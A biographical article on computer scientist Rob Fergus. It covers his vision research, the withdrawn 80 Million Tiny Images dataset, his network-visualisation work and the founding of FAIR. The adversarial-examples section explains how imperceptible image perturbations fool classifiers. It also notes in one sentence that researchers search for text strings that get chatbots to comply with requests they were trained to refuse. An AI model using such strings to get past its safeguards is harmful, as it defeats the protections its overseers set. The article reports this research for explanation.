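# Rob Fergus: his research career and his leadership of Meta's FAIR laboratory

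## Education and early vision research at Caltech, Oxford and MIT

Rob Fergus is a British-American computer scientist known for his work on neural networks and on computer vision, which is how machines extract information from images. He joined New York University in 2007 after a postdoc at MIT, and NYU now lists him as a professor of computer science. In 2009 he and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the university's CILVR Lab for machine learning, vision and robotics. In 2013 they co-founded FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory. From 2020 Fergus led the New York team of DeepMind, Google's AI company. In May 2025 he returned to Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, to head FAIR.

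Fergus started with object recognition, the problem of naming what an image shows, such as a face, a motorbike or a street. People do this easily, but a computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and two photographs of motorbikes may have hardly any of those numbers in common. Researchers therefore seldom try to write the rules by hand. Instead, they collect example images, called training data, and let a program adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it handles the examples well. In a neural network, the parameters are the strengths of connections between layers of simple units, each of which adds up the outputs of units in the layer before. Fergus made neural networks his main subject only at New York University. His early work relied on generative models, which describe in terms of probability how data come about, so that a program can calculate how likely a given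 image is or create new ones. Designers can build prior knowledge into a generative model, and Fergus's projects between 2000 and 2008 differ mostly in how much of it they use.

### From Cambridge to MIT

According to his CV from about 2008, Fergus studied electrical and information engineering at Pembroke College, Cambridge, from 1996 to 2000, and spent summers as a student at a firm in Wales building a computer-controlled test rig for servo motors. His vision work began in the summer of 1999, when he designed a car recognition system on an undergraduate research fellowship. He then went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where he completed an M.Sc. in electrical engineering under Pietro Perona in June 2002. He completed his doctorate (D.Phil.) at Oxford under Andrew Zisserman in October 2005, with a thesis called *Visual Object Category Recognition*. From 2005 to 2007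 he was a postdoctoral researcher with William Freeman at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL).

Fergus's CV lists Zisserman as his only doctoral adviser, though biographical notes often call Perona a co-adviser. On his homepage at the time, Fergus (2006) wrote that he had just completed his degree in Zisserman's Oxford group and had "also worked closely" with Perona. Perona had been his master's adviser and went on to co-author most of the papers that made up the doctoral work with him and Zisserman.

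### Recognising a category from its parts

The best known of those papers is *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning*, which Fergus, Perona and Zisserman presented in 2003 at CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. They wanted a program that could learn what motorbikes look like from photographs containing motorbikes, without anyone outlining the bike or pointing to its wheels. In *Object Category Recognition*, a plain-language page about the project, they list the difficulties: the bikes differ from one another, backgrounds are cluttered, other objects hide some of the parts, and size and lighting vary.

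The program begins with a saliency detector, which picks out small regions where the pattern of brightness is unusually complex compared with the surroundings. It tends to pick out wheel hubs and eyes, but also unwanted foliage. The program records each region's position, size (its scale) and appearance. To describe the appearance, it shrinks the region to a small standard patch and compresses the patch to a short list of numbers.

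A category, in this model, is a handful of parts. Each part has a typical appearance and a typical size, with a spread around each. The parts also have a joint layout, so that the model can represent the fact that one wheel sits at a certain distance from the other, give or take. Finally there is a probability that any given part is missing from view. What the program does not know is which region in a photograph corresponds to which part, if any. It therefore considers every possible assignment, written h, and adds up their probabilities. With X for the positions of the regions, S for their scales, A for their appearances and θ for the parameters of the category, the calculation is

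p(X, S, A | θ) = Σ_h p(A | X, S, h, θ) · p(X | S, h, θ) · p(S | h, θ) · p(h | θ)

The four factors score appearance, layout, relative size, and which parts are visible. The program then computes the probability of the same regions under a "background" model, which treats them as clutter, and divides the probability under the object model by this background probability. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, the program reports that the object is present.

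In a photograph of a motorbike in front of a hedge, an assignment that matches the two wheel parts to two round dark patches of similar size, about the right distance apart, scores well on every factor. An assignment that treats a clump of leaves as the front wheel fails on appearance and probably on layout too, so it adds almost nothing to the sum. In a photograph of the hedge alone, every assignment is like the second one, and the background model accounts for the regions better.

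To learn the parameters, the program repeats the same calculation. It starts from rough values, works out how plausible each assignment is in each training photograph, re-estimates the parameters with the assignments weighted by plausibility, and continues until the values settle. This takes a lot of computation, because a single image with 30 regions and six parts has some 540 million possible assignments. In 2005 the same three researchers published a sparser version that tied the position of each part to only one landmark part, which greatly reduced the computation.

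To test the model, Fergus and his co-authors split each set of photographs in half, trained on one half, and then asked the program to tell the other half from assorted background scenes. They set the threshold where the rate of misses equals the rate of false alarms. The figures are accuracies at that threshold, in per cent:

| Category | Images in set | Same settings for all categories | Region size tuned for each category | Scale-invariant model |
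|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorbikes | 800 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| Airplanes | 800 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| Faces | 435 | 96.4 | 96.8 | – |
| Spotted cats | 200 | 90.0 | 90.0 | – |
| Cars from the rear | 800 | – | – | 90.3 |

For motorbikes, 92.5% means that the program missed 30 of the 400 test photographs that contained a motorbike and wrongly detected one in 30 of 400 background images. In the first two experiments, the researchers rescaled the photographs so that the object was always the same size. In the third, they left the sizes unchanged and the model had to handle the variation. On motorbikes and airplanes, it did somewhat better than the untuned version had done with rescaled photographs.

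The negative images were random scenes, and telling a motorbike from a random scene is easier than telling it from a bicycle. Fergus and colleagues also acknowledged that the object has to be large enough in the picture to break into parts, that the model covers only one viewpoint, and that the program often misses the object altogether if the saliency detector fails to fire on it. Still, one method with the same settings had worked on four quite different categories, without anyone marking the parts by hand.

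The paper won the best paper prize at CVPR 2003, which Fergus said had about 1,000 submissions. INRIA's *CVPR Best Paper Awards* confirms the award, though some lecture slides wrongly call it the student prize. The thesis that grew out of this work won two British prizes in 2006, the British Computer Society's for the best computer science PhD thesis in the UK and the British Machine Vision Association's for the best in computer vision. CVPR (2013) gave the 2003 paper the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which, according to Pourbahrami's *Professor Perona Receives Longuet-Higgins Prize*, goes to CVPR papers from ten years earlier that had a fundamental impact on the field.

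### Learning from one image

The 2003 model still needed up to 400 training photographs per category, far more than a child needs. Fei-Fei Li, then at Caltech, worked with Fergus and Perona to reduce that number, and their method in *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (Li, Fergus and Perona, 2003) needed only one to five.

A part-based model is hard to learn from one photograph because it has hundreds of parameters, many of which describe variation. One photograph of a face shows how far apart that person's eyes are, but not how much that distance varies from face to face. A program that estimates every parameter from the one photograph will either fail or produce a model that accepts only near copies.

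The remedy was to bring in knowledge from categories the program had already learned. Li, Fergus and Perona first trained models of three categories on plentiful examples and looked at where their parameters fell: how variable the parts usually are, how tightly the layout usually holds. They wrote this down as a probability distribution over parameters, p(θ), called the prior. For the fourth category they combined it with the few new images by Bayes' rule:

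p(θ | images) ∝ p(images | θ) · p(θ)

With one image, the first factor on the right determines roughly what the parts look like and where they sit, while the prior determines how much they can vary. As more images arrive, the first factor has more influence and the prior has less. The left side is a distribution over possible models of the category. At recognition time the program averages over that distribution rather than relying on one poorly supported guess.

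*One-shot learning of object categories*, a 2006 journal paper by Li, Fergus and Perona, argued that previously learned categories help a model learn new ones "no matter how different these categories might be". This is plausible because what carries over is mostly general, such as the fact that objects have parts in a rough arrangement. Four categories were weak evidence for the claim, however, and in 2004 the same researchers' *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples* moved to 101. By their account, nobody had then published an algorithm tested on more than a handful. Their collection of about 9,000 images became a standard test set known as Caltech 101. Li later led the creation of ImageNet, a far larger labelled collection that helped bring neural networks back into vision research.

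Li, Fergus and Antonio Torralba, a vision researcher at MIT, also taught a short course on recognising and learning object categories. The course won a prize at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2005.

### Removing camera shake

At MIT Fergus extended his use of learned priors from objects to pixels. On a homepage from his years as an assistant professor in New York, he described his interest as statistical models of images, both at the level of objects and scenes and at the lower level of "pixels and edges". His main result at the lower level was a method for restoring blurred photographs, which he presented with Freeman, Barun Singh, Aaron Hertzmann and Sam Roweis at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH in 2006.

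If a camera moves while the shutter is open, every point of the scene smears along the same path. Fergus, Singh and colleagues, in *Removing Camera Shake from a Single Photograph*, write the blurred photograph B as

B = K ⊗ L + N

where L is the sharp image the camera would have taken had it stayed still, K is the blur kernel (a small picture of the path the camera traced), N is sensor noise, and ⊗ stands for convolution, the operation that replaces each point of L with a copy of K and adds up the copies. Only B is known. Many pairs of K and L would produce the same B, including the useless pair in which K is a single dot and L is the blurred photograph itself. To choose among them a program needs some idea of what sharp photographs look like.

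That idea came from research on natural images. The gradient at a pixel is the difference in brightness between it and its neighbour. In photographs of real scenes, most gradients are close to zero because surfaces such as walls and skies are smooth. A few are very large, where one object ends and another begins, and these are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Blur disturbs this pattern by spreading each abrupt jump over several moderate steps. Fergus and colleagues fitted a distribution to the gradients of one sharp street scene and used it as the prior for every photograph they processed. They added a second prior, on the kernel, which must have no negative entries and should be mostly zeros because it traces the camera's movement.

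They tried the obvious approach of searching for the single most probable combination of kernel and sharp image, but it failed. The search pushed nearly all gradients to zero, including the large ones, and returned an image in two flat tones. When they made it fit the data more closely, it returned the useless dot. So they approximated the whole range of plausible sharp images and their probabilities, adapting an algorithm that James Miskin and David MacKay had written for cartoons and line art, and picked the kernel that did best across that range. The program first estimates a kernel three pixels by three on a shrunken picture, then repeatedly enlarges and refines it up to full resolution. Finally, it recovers the sharp image with the Richardson-Lucy algorithm, a standard method from the 1970s.

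The user had to mark a patch with many edges, set an upper limit on the size of the blur and specify whether it was mainly horizontal or vertical. Processing a patch of 128 by 128 pixels then took ten minutes.

The equation assumes the same blur everywhere in the frame, which holds only if the camera shifts without rolling. To test this, Fergus and colleagues had eight people take handheld one-second exposures of a whiteboard with a black dot in each corner. The four dots in each picture left very similar trails. They also checked photographs in which a lamp or a glint in someone's eye had traced the camera's true path, and the estimated kernels looked much like the visible trails. In one family snapshot, the text on a child's jersey became legible. In another, the face and shirt came out sharp while the child's moving arm stayed blurred, as the model would predict, and ringing (false ripples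 beside strong edges) appeared near overexposed areas. Fergus and colleagues blamed most of the ringing on the final recovery step, which they thought could be improved. They judged the results by eye, mostly on pictures from personal albums, and gave no measured error against a sharp original. Still, a side-by-side comparison with the existing routine in Matlab, a standard package for numerical computing, clearly favored their method.

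### 80 Million Tiny Images

All of this work used a well-chosen model to make up for scarce data. Fergus's other large project at MIT took the opposite approach. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman asked how large a collection of pictures must be for a program to recognise things just by finding the most similar pictures in it. They published the full account in 2008, when Fergus was already in New York.

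The plan depended on making each image very small. Six volunteers sorted photographs into 15 kinds of scene at various resolutions. With colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, they were right more than 80% of the time, about seven points below their score at full size. Four people who looked for cars in similarly reduced pictures outperformed the best vision programs of the day, which were given the full-size versions.

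The researchers took their labels from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. They used all 75,062 of its non-abstract nouns. Over eight months, a program searched for each noun on seven image search engines and downloaded up to 3,000 pictures a word. This produced 97 million images, of which 79,302,017 remained after the researchers removed blank ones and duplicates within each word. The collection fitted on one hard disk. Nobody looked through all of it, but the team checked 3,526 pictures by hand and found that the share matching their labels fell further down a search engine's results, levelling off at around 44%.

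To recognise a new picture, the program took a vote among its 80 nearest neighbours, the stored images with the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference after small shifts and changes of scale. Each neighbour voted for its own noun and for every broader term above it in WordNet, so a picture filed under "chemist" also counted for "scientist", "person" and "organism". Votes from correct labels accumulated on the same branch of the WordNet tree, while those from wrong labels scattered across it.

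The method worked best for people, since 23% of the images had someone in them. On 1,018 Altavista search results for the word "person", the vote used no model of a person, yet it separated pictures with people from pictures without about as well as a dedicated face detector that had the full-size images. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the detector was built for faces seen from the front, and many people in photographs turn away or stand at a distance. Performance rose steadily as the collection grew from 7,900 images to 79 million, but the gains were logarithmic, so each further step required a multiple of the data.

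A few kinds of object, especially people and plants, fill most photographs, so even an enormous collection holds few examples of most other kinds. Torralba and colleagues wrote that these rarer kinds would still require sophisticated models and knowledge transferred from other categories. Fergus had worked with Li and Perona on learning from few examples.

### The withdrawal of the dataset

WordNet's nouns include slurs, and the program had searched for those along with the rest. The collection was online for more than a decade before anyone outside audited it. Vinay Prabhu, of the company UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, did so in *Large image datasets* (2020), as part of a wider critique of image collections in vision research. They found pictures of people filed under racial and other slurs, and called the inheritance of such categories the "WordNet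 effect". VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 pictures under one racist term. Prabhu and Birhane also objected that none of the people in the 79 million images had agreed to be there, and they quoted the remark about 23% of the pictures containing people as an example of how lightly researchers took consent.

The news site The Register took the findings to MIT, and on Monday 29 June 2020 a letter withdrawing the dataset appeared on the CSAIL website. Fox News reported that week that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman had signed it. They apologised and traced the problem to an automated procedure that had relied on WordNet's nouns. They gave the number of nouns as 53,464, whereas the 2008 paper gave 75,062. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reproduces their reasons for not repairing the collection. There were too many images to inspect,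 and people often cannot tell what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows, so "manual inspection, even if feasible, will not guarantee" that every offensive image is removed. They said the dataset would not return and asked researchers to delete their copies.

Deleting the offensive nouns from the list would have been easy. The ImageNet team, which also took its categories from WordNet, had taken this approach and, according to Prabhu and Birhane, judged only 158 of its 2,832 categories of people fit to keep. For Tiny Images, this would have left the pictures under tens of thousands of other words unchecked, and the small image size that made the collection possible in 2006 also made it impossible to clean.

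Part of Tiny Images survives in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets that other researchers drew from it and relabelled. Researchers have since used them to train and compare a great many neural networks. The relabelling removed the slurs in the original labels but did not address the lack of consent, which remains a fair complaint against at least CIFAR-100, since its categories include men, women, boys and girls.

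## New York University and the study of what neural networks learn

Fergus became an assistant professor at NYU's Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences in 2007, according to his CV. The CILVR Lab, which he and LeCun founded in 2009, gives 2008 as the year he joined NYU, possibly because he taught his first course, on computational photography, that spring. LeCun had come to NYU in 2003 after many years at AT&T, where he developed the convolutional network, a kind of neural network for images that few vision researchers were using in 2009.

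Most of them used hand-designed features, which are measurements a program takes from an image before it tries to name what the image shows. One popular set, HOG, records the directions of edges in each small patch, and its designers chose the details by experimenting on pictures of pedestrians. Only the last stage, which goes from features to a category, learned from examples. Fergus's 2003 object model also depended on a hand-designed saliency detector.

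In New York he began to work on learning the features too. In 2011, with Graham Taylor and his own doctoral student Matthew Zeiler, he published adaptive deconvolutional networks, a method that learned several layers of features from unlabeled images. In July 2012 he gave a lecture titled *Deep Learning Methods for Vision (Part 2)* at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles.

A few months later most of the field moved the same way. In the annual ImageNet competition, a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. In 2012, convolutional networks from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the best entry with hand-designed features. The Toronto design, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, became known as AlexNet. Nobody could explain in much detail why it did so well. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing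 and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called this "deeply unsatisfactory" and built a tool for looking inside the networks.

### How a convolutional network works

The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied closely resembles AlexNet. It takes in a colour picture 224 pixels square and passes it through eight layers. The first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7-by-7 grid of numbers for every colour channel. The program slides each filter across the picture two pixels at a time (a stride of two), and at each stop it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The total is high where the picture resembles the filter, so the totals form a map of where one pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain slant.

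The network then sets negative totals to zero (rectification) and applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each three-by-three neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the map and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. The second layer's filters slide across all 96 maps together, so they can respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. Each layer up to the fifth builds on the one below in the same way. In the sixth and seventh layers, every unit receives every output of the layer below, and the eighth layer turns the result into a probability for each category.

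Training sets the numbers in the filters. For each batch of training images, the program compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels. Using a procedure called backpropagation, it calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Zeiler and Fergus's program went through 1.3 million labelled images 70 times, which took about 12 days on one graphics card.

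Anyone can view a trained network's first-layer filters as small patches of colour. A fourth-layer filter is a set of weights on the third layer's outputs, so displaying it as an image would not show what it detects.

### From a unit's activity back to pixels

To see what the higher layers respond to, Zeiler and Fergus adapted their deconvolutional network of 2011. In this work it learns nothing, and only runs the operations of the trained network backwards. They put a photograph through the network, pick one activation, such as the strongest response of one fourth-layer filter, and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they repeat three steps, layer by layer, until they reach the pixels:

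1. Unpooling. Max pooling throws away all but the largest value in each neighbourhood, so it has no exact inverse. On the way up, however, the program notes where each maximum was, and on the way down it puts the value back in that place.
2. Rectification. The program sets negative values to zero, as it did on the way up.
3. Filtering. The program applies the same filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, and so spreads each value over the patch in the layer below that gave rise to it.

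The resulting image resembles a fragment of the original photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out. This explains only one response to one photograph, so to find out what each filter responds to in general, Zeiler and Fergus looked at its nine strongest responses among 50,000 images that the network had not trained on.

The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh. The fourth included filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs. The fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

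The grass suggests that the network might recognise objects from their surroundings. To test this, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of the correct label, and the top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer filter responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering a wheel reduced the probability of the correct label the most. The most active filter is therefore not always the one that matters most to the classification. The test also supported the reconstructions, because a filter's activity dropped when the square covered the region its reconstruction had highlighted. However, they showed only three photographs, which illustrate the method but are too few to establish how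 often networks rely on background.

In a smaller experiment, Zeiler and Fergus returned to the question behind Fergus's doctoral work. Unlike his 2003 model, a convolutional network has no explicit parts, and they tested whether it learned something similar anyway. They covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how much the resulting change in fifth-layer activations varied from dog to dog. Covering an eye or the nose scored between 0.067 and 0.079, compared with 0.107 for covering random places, with lower scores meaning more consistent changes. The network seemed to treat one dog's left eye somewhat like another's, but the test used only five dogs, and the difference had mostly disappeared by the seventh layer.

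### Repairing AlexNet's first layers

The pictures also exposed faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters, 11 pixels square, had mostly learned either very fine or very coarse patterns and little in between. In the second layer, the reconstructions contained false regular patterns, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of four pixels: the filter skipped so much that it misrepresented fine detail. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 and the stride to two. Both faults cleared up, and the error rate fell. These are the percentages of ImageNet 2012 images for which all five guesses were wrong:

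| Networks (predictions averaged) | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2 | – |
| Modified version, one network | 16.5 | – |
| AlexNet, five networks | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Modified version, five networks | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| AlexNet, seven networks, with extra training images | 15.4 | 15.3 |
| Modified version, six networks, one with wider middle layers | 14.7 | 14.8 |

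When both sides use the same number of networks, which is the fair comparison, the modified version gains 1.7 points with one network and 1.1 with five. The two repairs may not account for all of the gain, because the modified version also restores connections in the middle layers that Krizhevsky had left out to split AlexNet between two graphics cards. Still, a researcher had found a problem by looking inside a large network and had fixed it, and the result was the best published on this test at the time.

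Zeiler and Fergus then tested whether the learned features were useful outside ImageNet. They froze the first seven layers and retrained only the last one on Caltech 101, the collection that had grown out of Fergus's work with Li and Perona. With 30 training images per category, accuracy was 86.5%, against 84.3% for the best earlier method. A network of the same design trained only on Caltech 101 reached 46.5%. On Caltech 256, a larger successor, the retrained network did better with six training images per category than the leading method did with 60. They had first removed from the ImageNet training set the few pictures that also appeared in the Caltech collections. On PASCAL, whose photographs show whole scenes with several objects, the retrained network averaged 79.0%, below the leading method's 82.2%. Still, the Caltech results left little reason to design features by hand for those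 tests. Unlike the one-shot method of 2003, the network carried over the features themselves, and it had needed over a million labelled images to learn them.

### ZFNet and Clarifai

Other researchers named the modified network ZFNet, after its makers' initials. The name has caused some confusion. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), for example, applies it to the deconvolutional network, which was only the tool used to examine what a convolutional network had learned.

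Clarifai, a company that Zeiler had founded, won the 2013 ImageNet competition, although many accounts name ZFNet as the winner. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists Zeiler as the only member of the Clarifai team, with an error rate of 11.7%, or 11.2% with outside training data. Zeiler and Fergus entered separately for NYU under the name ZF and came third among the teams, with an error rate of 13.5% for an average of five networks. Zeiler used the visualisation technique to choose Clarifai's design as well. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, cites the Zeiler and Fergus paper for both entries, which may be where the confusion started.

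### Single units and random directions

Reading a network filter by filter assumes that single units are the meaningful pieces. In December 2013, a month after the visualisation paper appeared, Fergus co-authored *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which challenged that assumption. His co-authors were Christian Szegedy, Wojciech Zaremba, Ilya Sutskever, Joan Bruna, Dumitru Erhan and Ian Goodfellow. The seven researchers came from Google, NYU, Facebook and the University of Montreal.

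Write φ(x) for the list of activations in one layer when the network receives image x. To study unit i, researchers usually look for the images that maximise

⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

where e_i is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, so that the product simply reads off that unit. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random list v, which gives a random mixture of all the units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most excited a single unit had something in common, such as a diagonal stroke. So did the images that scored highest on a random mixture. The same happened with AlexNet and photographs. They concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that the individual units are not a privileged way of dividing it up.

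They judged all this by eye, from the few top-scoring images in each case. The finding makes it risky to treat a unit as the network's "dog face detector", though the reconstructions from the visualisation paper still describe what activated a given unit in a given photograph.

### Adversarial examples

The other finding, a surprising one, made the paper famous. When a network recognised a photograph, of a bus for example, Szegedy and colleagues could always make it misclassify the photograph with changes too small to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

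Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to image x, with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and let l be some wrong label. The task is to find the smallest perturbation r that produces l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition is that the network gives the wrong answer, and the second that the result is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they solved an easier problem in its place:

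minimise c·|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss is the error measure that the network was trained to reduce, calculated as if l were the correct label. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. The program tries different values of c and looks for a small perturbation that still changes the network's answer. The procedure resembles training, except that the program adjusts the pixels and keeps the parameters fixed.

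Fergus and his colleagues made slight changes to images that caused the networks to misclassify them, and this worked on every image they tried, in every network they tested. They altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly so that it labelled them all "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the root mean square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065, which is less than two levels on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

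The small networks trained on digits needed larger changes, about 0.06. A simple linear classifier held to very small weights was the hardest to fool, at 0.14, but it got a fifth of ordinary test digits wrong. Random noise was far less harmful than a chosen perturbation. With noise of standard deviation 1, a network still got 51% of the digits right, though people could hardly read them.

One might suppose that each network has its own accidental weak spots. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on one half, and network C, with the same design as A, on the other. Then they altered test digits to fool A and showed them to all three. The figures are error rates in per cent:

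| Alteration to the test digits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation that fools A (average 0.062) | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| The same perturbation, enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

At the smallest size, the perturbations transferred only weakly to network C, which shared no training images with network A. When enlarged, they made it misclassify 43% of the digits, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Transfer matters in practice because an attacker who cannot inspect a system can build a similar one, find perturbations that work on it, and try them on the target. The evidence in 2013 came from small non-convolutional networks that classified digits, so it did not show how well perturbations transferred between large image networks.

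Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation. They suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare, so that ordinary test images almost never include one, but still lie close to nearly every image, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product across all layers is nearly 800,000. Limits this large are consistent with instability but don't prove it, whereas small ones would have ruled out adversarial examples.

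Other early explanations were extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear function adds up its inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that each push the total in the same direction have a large combined effect. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if different networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. Goodfellow and his colleagues used this linearity to generate adversarial examples much faster.

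Neither explanation led to a complete defence against adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit-recognition network, which reduced its error on ordinary test images from about 1.6% to under 1.2%. As of 2025, training on adversarial examples was still the standard defence for image classifiers, though it makes attacks harder and does not rule them out. Researchers have also applied the idea of adversarial examples to language models, searching for strings of text that get a chatbot to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

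This is Fergus's best-known work with a bearing on AI safety. It showed that a network that is highly accurate on ordinary test images can still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. However, his views on the risks of AI cannot be inferred from this finding, which is about how networks behave.

### Students and honours

Several of Fergus's doctoral students founded companies. Zeiler started Clarifai, which sells image recognition. Zaremba, who received his doctorate in 2016, co-founded OpenAI. Denis Yarats co-founded Perplexity, an AI search company. Alexander Rives co-founded EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, and joined the MIT faculty. Two other students became industry researchers in 2018, Remi Denton at Google and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar at Facebook.

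LeCun lists Zaremba, Denton and Sukhbaatar as students he supervised jointly with Fergus. His list also includes Rives's 2024 doctorate, but without mentioning Fergus. Biographical notes usually list Rives as one of Fergus's students, though, and ML Anthology's *Fergus, Rob* shows that Rives and Fergus were publishing together by 2020.

Fergus received a CAREER award, which is the US National Science Foundation's main grant for junior faculty, and a Sloan Research Fellowship for early-career scientists. He held the Sloan fellowship by November 2013, when he and Zeiler acknowledged it in the visualisation paper.

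Papers from his NYU years later won two prizes. In 2022, the European Conference on Computer Vision gave its test-of-time award, the Koenderink Prize, to *Indoor Segmentation and Support Inference from RGBD Images* (2012), by Nathan Silberman, Derek Hoiem, Pushmeet Kohli and Fergus (ECCV, 2022). They had used a camera that records distance as well as colour. Their program divided pictures of messy rooms into floor, walls, supporting surfaces and objects, and worked out what was resting on what. The 1,449 labelled images they released with it, now called NYU Depth V2, became a standard test set for estimating depth and interpreting indoor scenes.

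The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) gave its first test-of-time award in 2024, choosing among papers from 2013 and 2014. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was the runner-up to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling (ICLR, 2024), although NYU announced that Bruna and Fergus had received the award. The organisers credited the runner-up with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences against them.

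## Co-founding FAIR and leading DeepMind's New York team

In December 2013, Facebook announced a new AI research laboratory and brought in LeCun and Fergus to build it. Fergus worked there until 2020, when he moved to DeepMind. He kept his NYU professorship throughout, and much of his research in these years was joint work between NYU students and his colleagues in industry.

### How Facebook recruited LeCun and Fergus

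In 2013 Facebook hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google's deep learning group. Ranzato had been LeCun's student and had published with him and Fergus in 2009. LeCun told The Daily Beast that Ranzato's quick results impressed Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who decided it might be time to create a research laboratory.

LeCun described what followed in an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science. Facebook first asked him and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, for advice on getting into the field. When the company asked whether he would join, he declined and suggested other people. He told Zuckerberg, "I'm not leaving NYU and I'm not leaving New York." Zuckerberg accepted both conditions, and the laboratory's New York office opened up the street from the university. LeCun did not mention Fergus in the interview, and little is public about how Facebook approached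 Fergus.

Sources date FAIR's founding to September 2013, December 2013 or 2014. LeCun first announced the lab in a post on his Facebook page on 9 December 2013. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) quotes the post, in which LeCun wrote that Facebook "has created a new research laboratory" and that he would direct it while staying at NYU part-time. The Conversation reported that week that Facebook had appointed both LeCun and Fergus to lead new laboratories in New York, California and London.

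The September date refers to an earlier group. Salon's *Facebook launches advanced AI effort to find meaning in your posts* (2013), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, described eight people known inside the company as the "AI team", who had just begun to apply deep learning to Facebook's data. When LeCun's appointment became public, Business Insider's *Facebook Just Hired A Man Who Teaches Computers To Think* treated that team and the new laboratory as the same. The later date is probably when work started, since Daily Research News Online's *Facebook and NYU to Open Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2013) reported that LeCun was due to take up his post on 1 January 2014. December 2013 is the best date for the founding, and Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) also gives late 2013.

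### What FAIR was for

Facebook had long avoided research not tied to a product. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, called FAIR "a big change for the company" in an interview for *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?* (Kahn, 2020). LeCun made human-like intelligence the laboratory's goal and insisted that its researchers publish their work. Schroepfer still judged FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, but gave it more time than he would give a product team.

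Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* reported that in 2015 the lab had about 30 research scientists and 15 engineers, and that Fergus led its vision team. The team's work already helped Facebook tag people in photographs automatically, and Fergus wanted to move on to video, which often has no description that a search could use. A test system could tell baseball from softball and rafting from kayaking. That year Fergus also co-authored a paper on convolutional networks whose filters cover several successive frames, which lets them respond to movement.

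Fortune (2018) reported that FAIR had about 170 people by July 2018. That September, Fergus said he spent most of his time recruiting, and that almost everyone FAIR offered a job also had an offer from a company such as Google, Amazon or Intel.

In 2018, Facebook described his double appointment as common at FAIR. Researchers divided their time between the laboratory and a university, where they continued to teach and supervise students, and Facebook gave money to the universities it hired from. The two 2015 papers described below have NYU doctoral students as first authors and FAIR researchers among the other authors.

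### End-to-end memory networks

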